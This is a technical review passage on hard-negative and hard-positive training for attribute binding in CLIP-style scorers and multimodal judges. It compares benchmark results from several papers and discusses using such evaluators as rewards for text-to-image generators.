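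Detecting only features no longer works as a shortcut, because each caption's swapped twin is now always in the batch. For the picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, a scorer that detects only features gives both captions the same score, so it cannot get the loss below 0.69. If training raises the true caption's cosine similarity to the image just 0.03 above the twin's, at a temperature of 0.01, the loss from this comparison falls to about 0.05.

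NegCLIP creates its hard negatives with a program that swaps two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases in a COCO caption. In "a red cube and a blue sphere", swapping either the nouns or the adjectives assigns each color to the wrong object. But swapping the noun phrases gives "a blue sphere and a red cube", which is still true, so NegCLIP will sometimes train CLIP to reject a correct caption.

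Yuksekgonul and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on COCO without the negatives, to separate their effect from that of the extra training. On ARO's attribute test, CLIP scored 62 per cent, this control 65, and NegCLIP, which was trained with the negatives, 71. The negatives therefore account for about two thirds of the gain. They mattered more for relations, where CLIP scored 59, the control 63 and NegCLIP 81, and for word order in COCO captions, where the scores were 46, 36 and 86. These were large gains in 2022, but SugarCrepe later traced much of the benefit of such training to badly made wrong captions. NegCLIP also lost three points on ImageNet.

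The swapped captions train the scorer to choose between two captions for one picture, but a system that selects pictures has to choose between pictures for one caption. NegCLIP also adds a similar picture for each picture in the batch, chosen from its three nearest neighbours in COCO, but COCO seldom contains the same scene with two colours exchanged. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) reports that CLIP and NegCLIP both had an image score of 11.0 on Winoground, which measures this choice between pictures.

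### Rewordings that keep the meaning

A scorer can lower the NegCLIP loss without learning which attributes belong to which objects. Every altered caption in training counts as wrong, so the scorer only has to check that a caption roughly fits the picture and does not look altered. The second check needs only the text, much like the grammar score that researchers added to a captioner's CLIP reward.

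*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh et al., 2024) tests for this shortcut with hard positives. Each test item has a picture, its original caption, a wrong caption and a true rewording, which is the hard positive. In 28,748 items from ARO's attribute test, the rewording changes only the order of the phrases. "The crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open door and the crouched cat", while the wrong caption has an open cat and a crouched door. In another 27,443 items, the rewording and the wrong caption each replace one word or phrase of the original. For example, "brown grass" becomes "chestnut grass" in the rewording and "blue grass" in the wrong caption.

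They tested CLIP and seven versions of it fine-tuned on hard negatives by other researchers, including NegCLIP and DAC-LLM, which was also trained on detailed captions written by a language model. The table gives the percentage of items on which each true caption outscored the wrong one. The rewording columns are calculated from the published figures. Random scores would give 50 per cent for either true caption alone and 33 per cent for both.

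| Scorer | Replaced word: original | Rewording | Both | Changed order: original | Rewording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 55.2 | 46.8 | 60.5 | 60.4 | 49.6 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 70.9 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 50.3 | 48.9 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 61.1 |
| New model, hard negatives only | 73.9 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 74.3 | 71.8 | 60.5 |
| New model, hard negatives and positives | 69.0 | 63.9 | 58.0 | 73.2 | 71.9 | 61.1 |

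The evidence of a shortcut is strong for replaced words. DAC-LLM scored the original caption above the wrong one 87.6 per cent of the time, but it scored a true rewording above the wrong caption only half the time, which is worse than CLIP before hard-negative training. Its average score was slightly lower for true rewordings (0.131) than for wrong captions (0.134). It scored the original captions much lower than CLIP did (0.16 against 0.23), so a team that kept CLIP's pass mark would reject many good pictures.

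The results for changed order are closer to attribute binding and more encouraging. Each fine-tuned scorer in the table scored the rewording above the wrong pairing almost as often as it did the original. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues nevertheless call these models oversensitive, because the share of items on which only one of the two true captions outscored the wrong pairing rose from 21.7 per cent for CLIP to 26.4 per cent for NegCLIP. But the share on which neither did fell from 28.7 to 16.9 per cent, and the share on which both did rose, so NegCLIP had mostly turned complete failures into partial failures or successes.

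That still does not prove that these scorers learned to bind attributes to objects. A scorer can do well on this ARO test without the pictures by choosing the more plausible caption. Hard positives can reveal that a scorer penalises alterations, but not that it penalises odd sentences, because a hard positive such as "the open door and the crouched cat" is as plausible as the original.

To test what hard positives would recover, the researchers used Llama 2 to reword 591,753 COCO captions and trained CLIP on the rewordings and an equal number of hard negatives. Compared with training on negatives alone, the success rate on replaced-word items rose from 58.5 to 63.9 per cent for rewordings and fell from 73.9 to 69.0 per cent for original captions. The rates were almost unchanged on items with changed order. A model trained on hard positives alone did badly on both tests, presumably because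 it had learned that alterations never matter. The benefit also depended partly on which kinds of change were used in training. A model trained only on changes of order got both captions right on 51.6 per cent of the replaced-word items, compared with 58.0 per cent for the model trained on both kinds.

A penalty for altered-looking captions cancels out when a scorer compares two pictures for the same prompt, as the text bias in caption likelihoods does. Any accuracy the scorer gained from the penalty therefore doesn't help it choose between pictures. When the policy writes captions, the penalty would push it towards the phrasing of the evaluator's training data.

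### Adding pictures to the negatives

Unlike NegCLIP, *TripletCLIP* (2024) gives each negative caption a matching picture. A language model changes a caption so that it no longer fits its picture, and an image generator draws a picture for the changed caption. The scorer trains on both pictures and both captions. When trained on each of two web collections, it scored at least six points higher on SugarCrepe than a scorer trained with NegCLIP's method. Part of that gain came from better-written captions, because NegCLIP also improved when a language model wrote its negative captions.

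The method relies on the image generator to depict the changed caption correctly. If the caption asks for a blue banana and a yellow car and the generator draws the usual yellow banana, the scorer trains on a misbound picture labelled as correct.

Peleg and colleagues' method, CLIC, makes negatives from photographs rather than generated pictures. It joins two random photographs into one picture, joins their captions, and then swaps a word from one caption with a word from the other. If one photograph shows a red cube and the other a blue sphere, the new caption could describe "a blue cube" and "a red sphere". Every word still fits something in the joined picture, but the colors are paired with the wrong shapes. A million photographs can form about 500 billion pairs, so the method is unlikely to run out of new negatives. However, it can swap any two words of the same class, including prepositions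 and numbers, so only some of the negatives are misbindings.

Each joined picture also has four correct captions. Two of them contain the same sentences in opposite orders, and one term of the loss pulls their vectors together. CLIC trains only the text encoder, which worked better than training the whole model. Applying a linear map to CLIP's caption vectors had also worked earlier, and both results suggest that the image vectors already contain much of the information about which attribute belongs to which object.

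Peleg and colleagues tested these methods on SugarCrepe and on SugarCrepe++, which adds a second correct caption in different words and requires both to score higher than the wrong one. The models in the table all started from the same small CLIP model. For RedCaps, a collection of web pictures, CLIC used detailed machine-written captions.

| Scorer | SugarCrepe, swaps | SugarCrepe++, swaps | Winoground, groups | ImageNet |
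|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.7 | 45.7 | 8.7 | 63.3 |
| NegCLIP | 76.5 | 56.4 | 8.0 | 60.9 |
| DAC-LLM | 74.6 | 32.2 | 4.7 | 51.1 |
| TripletCLIP | 69.6 | 43.4 | 8.2 | 54.8 |
| CLIC, trained on COCO | 69.3 | 52.9 | 10.0 | 62.7 |
| CLIC, trained on RedCaps | 72.6 | 61.5 | 10.7 | 62.3 |

All five fine-tuned models beat CLIP on SugarCrepe's swaps, but DAC-LLM and TripletCLIP scored below CLIP on those in SugarCrepe++, where two correct captions must both outscore the incorrect one. The version of CLIC trained on RedCaps improved on CLIP in both tests and lost little accuracy on ImageNet. Peleg and colleagues also describe the version trained on COCO as better than NegCLIP, which was trained on the same data. In matching captions to images, it did better than NegCLIP on replaced words in SugarCrepe++, but worse on replaced words in SugarCrepe and on swaps in both tests. None of the models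 reached the chance level of 16.67 per cent on Winoground's group score.

When Peleg and colleagues added CLIC's components one at a time, the swapped words alone improved results on SugarCrepe but not on SugarCrepe++. The extra correct captions and the term that pulls their vectors together produced most of the gain on SugarCrepe++. This is further evidence that a scorer needs examples of harmless changes as well as harmful ones. The full method raised the swap score on SugarCrepe++ from 60.6 to 75.1 per cent when applied to CLIPS, a larger and stronger model of CLIP's type.

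### Assigning words to regions

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BindCLIP*, leave both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and train a small scorer, with about 521,000 parameters, to match words with regions of the picture. It takes one picture and two candidate captions. If Cₜₚ is the similarity between word t and region p, the scorer looks for the assignment Q that maximizes

Σ Qₜₚ Cₜₚ + ε H(Q)

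H(Q) is the entropy, which keeps the assignment from becoming all or nothing, and ε sets its weight. Each word has a fixed amount to distribute over the regions, and each region can take only a fixed amount. If "red" takes up most of the cube's region, "blue" has to go elsewhere. Both captions get the same total amount, so a longer caption has no advantage. Song and colleagues trained the scorer on 143,188 pairs of captions with replaced objects and attributes, swapped roles, negations and changed positions.

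The gains over plain CLIP were small. The relation score on ARO rose from 53.8 to 57.2 per cent, and the attribute score from 61.6 to 63.5. The score on SugarCrepe's swapped attributes rose by 3.2 points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.5 to 6.6, so this could be chance. The 0.9-point gain on SugarCrepe as a whole could also be chance.

An untrained alternative, which added the best word-to-region similarities to CLIP's score, gained 1.8 points on SugarCrepe. The gain came from favouring shorter captions, since many of the benchmark's wrong captions have an extra phrase. On pairs of equal length, the method did slightly worse than CLIP.

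In a further test, Song and colleagues kept the total for each word and region but discarded the information about which word went with which region. ARO's relation score fell by 0.97 points, as they expected, but the attribute score rose by 0.88, so matching words to regions was not what improved the attribute score. BindCLIP's central mechanism seems to help the model learn where things are, but it slightly hurts the model's ability to assign attributes to objects.

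### Hard negatives for multimodal models

Many judges are multimodal language models, which need different training than CLIP does. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Ranjith Chodavarapu tests whether hard negatives help three such models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Idefics2-8B. The models are small and dated, but the experiment has better controls than most.

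The questions come from CompHall, a new set of 2,860 questions about positions, colours, counts, and parts or possessions. Each has one right answer and two wrong ones. For "What color is the handle in the image?", one wrong answer is normally the colour of another object in the picture and the other is an unrelated colour. Chodavarapu trained each model on up to 1,996 questions with three random seeds, then tested it with the real pictures and with plain gray ones.

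The loss combines ordinary training on the right answer with two terms that push its score above those of the wrong answers. One of these terms uses a margin of 0.5. In the first version, the score was an average over every position in the input. About 97 per cent of those positions were image placeholders, which are the same whichever answer follows. The scores of right and wrong answers therefore differed by only 0.004 on average, which was too small to be a useful training signal. LLaVA-NeXT's counting accuracy on CV-Bench, an independent benchmark, fell from 63.1 to 12.6 per cent. Its overall accuracy on CompHall barely changed, so the fault would not have been visible from that benchmark alone. When Chodavarapu scored only the words of the answer, the average difference rose to 0.83.

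The next table gives accuracy on CV-Bench's spatial questions after training with the corrected loss. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Training questions | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 62.8 | 63.8 |
| All four types | 60.8 | 85.9 | 69.8 |
| Spatial only | 64.5 | 87.1 | 68.7 |
| All except spatial | 57.6 | 66.1 | 66.1 |

Training on all four question types raised the three models' accuracy by 3.2, 23.1 and 6.0 points. For the two LLaVA models, nearly all of the gain depended on the spatial questions. Idefics2 gained almost half as much from the other types as from spatial questions. These figures average over both orders of the two answer options. In the benchmark's own order, LLaVA-1.5's gain looked twice as large and Idefics2's almost disappeared, because the untrained models were biased toward certain options when uncertain.

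LLaVA-NeXT's gains partly transferred from one kind of spatial question to another. After training only on left-or-right questions, it also improved on above-or-below questions, from 65.4 to 78.8 per cent, which is about two thirds of the gain from training on all the spatial questions. But the improvement did not extend far beyond this format. On true-or-false statements about spatial relations, no model gained more than about three points, and training on all four question types did not significantly improve counting on CV-Bench.

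The results for colour questions are the most relevant to attribute binding. This table compares each model before training and after training on all four types, in per cent:

| Model | Real picture, before | After | Gray picture, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 50.5 | 54.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 79.0 | 79.0 | 51.4 | 56.2 |
| Idefics2 | 73.3 | 79.0 | 52.4 | 59.7 |

After training on hard negatives, Idefics2's score on the colour questions rose by 5.7 points with the pictures and by 7.3 points without them. Seeing the pictures helped all three models less than it had before the training. The test had only 105 colour questions, so these changes amount to a handful of answers, but they provide no evidence that hard negatives taught the models to match colours with objects.

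Before training, between 62 and 77 per cent of the models' wrong answers to colour questions named the nearby object's colour rather than the unrelated one, though this preference was statistically significant for only one model. With a gray picture, the wrong answers split about evenly between the two. Misbinding would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to name any visible colour.

It is also unclear whether the hard negatives had any effect. LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3 per cent on CompHall when trained on the right answers alone, and 51.5 per cent with the full loss, which adds wrong answers. Chodavarapu ran this comparison only on LLaVA-1.5, the model with the smallest gain on CV-Bench, so how much the negatives contributed to LLaVA-NeXT's 23-point gain is unknown.

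After training on hard negatives, LLaVA-1.5 also answered "yes" more often, with its share of "yes" answers rising from 43 to 62 per cent on the hardest part of POPE, a test of whether named objects are in a picture. An unbiased model would answer "yes" about half the time. An evaluator that scores pictures by the probability of "yes" could therefore accept more wrong pictures at a fixed threshold after such training.

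### Using the wrong caption when scoring

A hard negative can be useful without any training. Let c be the prompt and c′ the prompt with its colours exchanged. A system could rank pictures by

R(I) = S(I, c) − S(I, c′)

instead of S(I, c). If the scorer likes one picture better for its sharpness, whatever the caption, that preference raises both terms and cancels. For a pair of pictures that match c and c′, R chooses the right one whenever the pairing has any positive effect on the scores. This is the condition that Zhu and colleagues used for their more lenient benchmark score, and SigLIP met it on 88 per cent of ColorSwap items. A picture with cubes and spheres in both colours fits both captions about equally, so R would be near zero for it.

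But R compares the prompt with only one error. With four objects in four different colours, there are 23 wrong ways to assign the colours, and only six of them come from exchanging two colours. A scorer that had learned binding would also handle the other 17, but one that had only learned to recognise exchanges might not. Exchanged captions also don't cover other faults, such as a red cube that turns the floor beneath it red.

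### Errors the author did not imagine

Hard negatives for training have the same limit, because someone has to think of each kind of error before the evaluator can train on it. An optimizer will move towards any picture that scores well, including pictures with kinds of errors that the person who wrote the negatives didn't think of.

In *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*, Khan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator against an evaluator that had learned from hard negatives. They collected about 5,000 pictures from GPT-Image-1.5, checked them by hand and wrote up to seven wrong prompts for each, with a target score for every prompt. For a picture of a pink cat and yellow scissors, the true prompt gets 1, a prompt with one colour changed gets 0.75, one with both colours changed gets 0.5, and one with both objects changed gets 0. The evaluator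 learned to predict these scores from half-finished pictures, so it could reward individual generation steps.

They then froze the evaluator and used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Under the same fast training method, the table compares the evaluator with the GenEval reward, which uses an object detector. The last column is a human-preference score for the GenEval 2 pictures.

| Training reward | GenEval 2 | T2I-CompBench++ | Preference score |
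|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 52.4 | 6.7 |
| GenEval | 22.7 | 58.6 | 4.5 |
| Graded hard negatives | 21.4 | 59.4 | 8.1 |

The evaluator trained on hard negatives improved composition about as much as the detector did, without the same loss of appeal. So a list of imagined errors can make a useful reward, at least over a limited run. But these totals do not count swapped colours. The colour changes that Khan and colleagues describe for the cat and scissors all introduce a colour missing from the picture, such as purple. A scorer that registered only which colours were present could get those right.

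### Mining the policy's own mistakes

A team could instead collect its negatives from the policy. It would run the optimizer against the current evaluator for a short time, draw many pictures for each prompt and keep those with the highest scores. People would then sort these pictures into correct ones, swaps, repeated objects and other errors. For each high-scoring error, the team would find a correct picture for the same prompt and train the evaluator to prefer it, using the loss

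−log σ(r(correct) − r(wrong))

Training on this loss weights each pair by σ(r(wrong) − r(correct)). The weight is 0.88 if the wrong picture scores 2 higher than the correct one and 0.12 if it scores 2 lower, so the evaluator's worst mistakes have the most influence. The team would then resume training the policy against the new evaluator and repeat the process, because the policy may learn to exploit another fault.

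Finding faulty pictures takes less labelling if people check high-scoring pictures instead of random ones. In the earlier example of repeated objects, 1 per cent of the generator's pictures had the fault, so people would have to label about 100 random pictures to find one. Among the winners of best-of-64 selection, 47 per cent had it, so they would have to label only about two.

The correct pictures should also come from the policy. If they came from photographs or a better generator, the evaluator could learn to recognise the policy's style and penalise all of its pictures, much as it might learn to reject altered captions. Mao and colleagues take a similar risk when they retrain PickScore with another generator's pictures as references. Correct pictures of unusual scenes, such as a blue banana, would serve as hard positives.

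*IterComp* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is probably the closest experiment to this loop. Three experts ranked pictures from six generators, and for 1,500 of the prompts they judged mainly whether each attribute was on the right object. These rankings gave 22,500 pairs for training a reward model on attribute binding. Two more reward models covered relations. After each round of training, the generator being trained produced a new picture for every prompt, and these pictures were added to the reward models' training data.

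Unlike in the loop above, the reward model ranks each new picture against the original six. Suppose the generator draws a blue cube and a red sphere by mistake, and the reward model scores that picture highest. The next round then contains six new comparisons in its favour, including one against the picture the experts liked best. The experts' rankings of the original pictures stay in the data and may limit the error, but nobody corrects the new labels. Zhang and colleagues report better composition than earlier methods, but the original expert rankings alone could explain the improvement.

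To test the loop properly, a team would need labels from outside the evaluator in every round. A second judge model would be cheaper than people, but it may miss the same attribute swaps. Checking each object in a separate crop would at least fail in different ways. The team should also hold some kinds of error out of training and measure how the evaluator ranks them after each round. If scores drop only for the errors used in training, the evaluator has learned to penalize those specific errors, and optimizing the policy may still find others that it misses.
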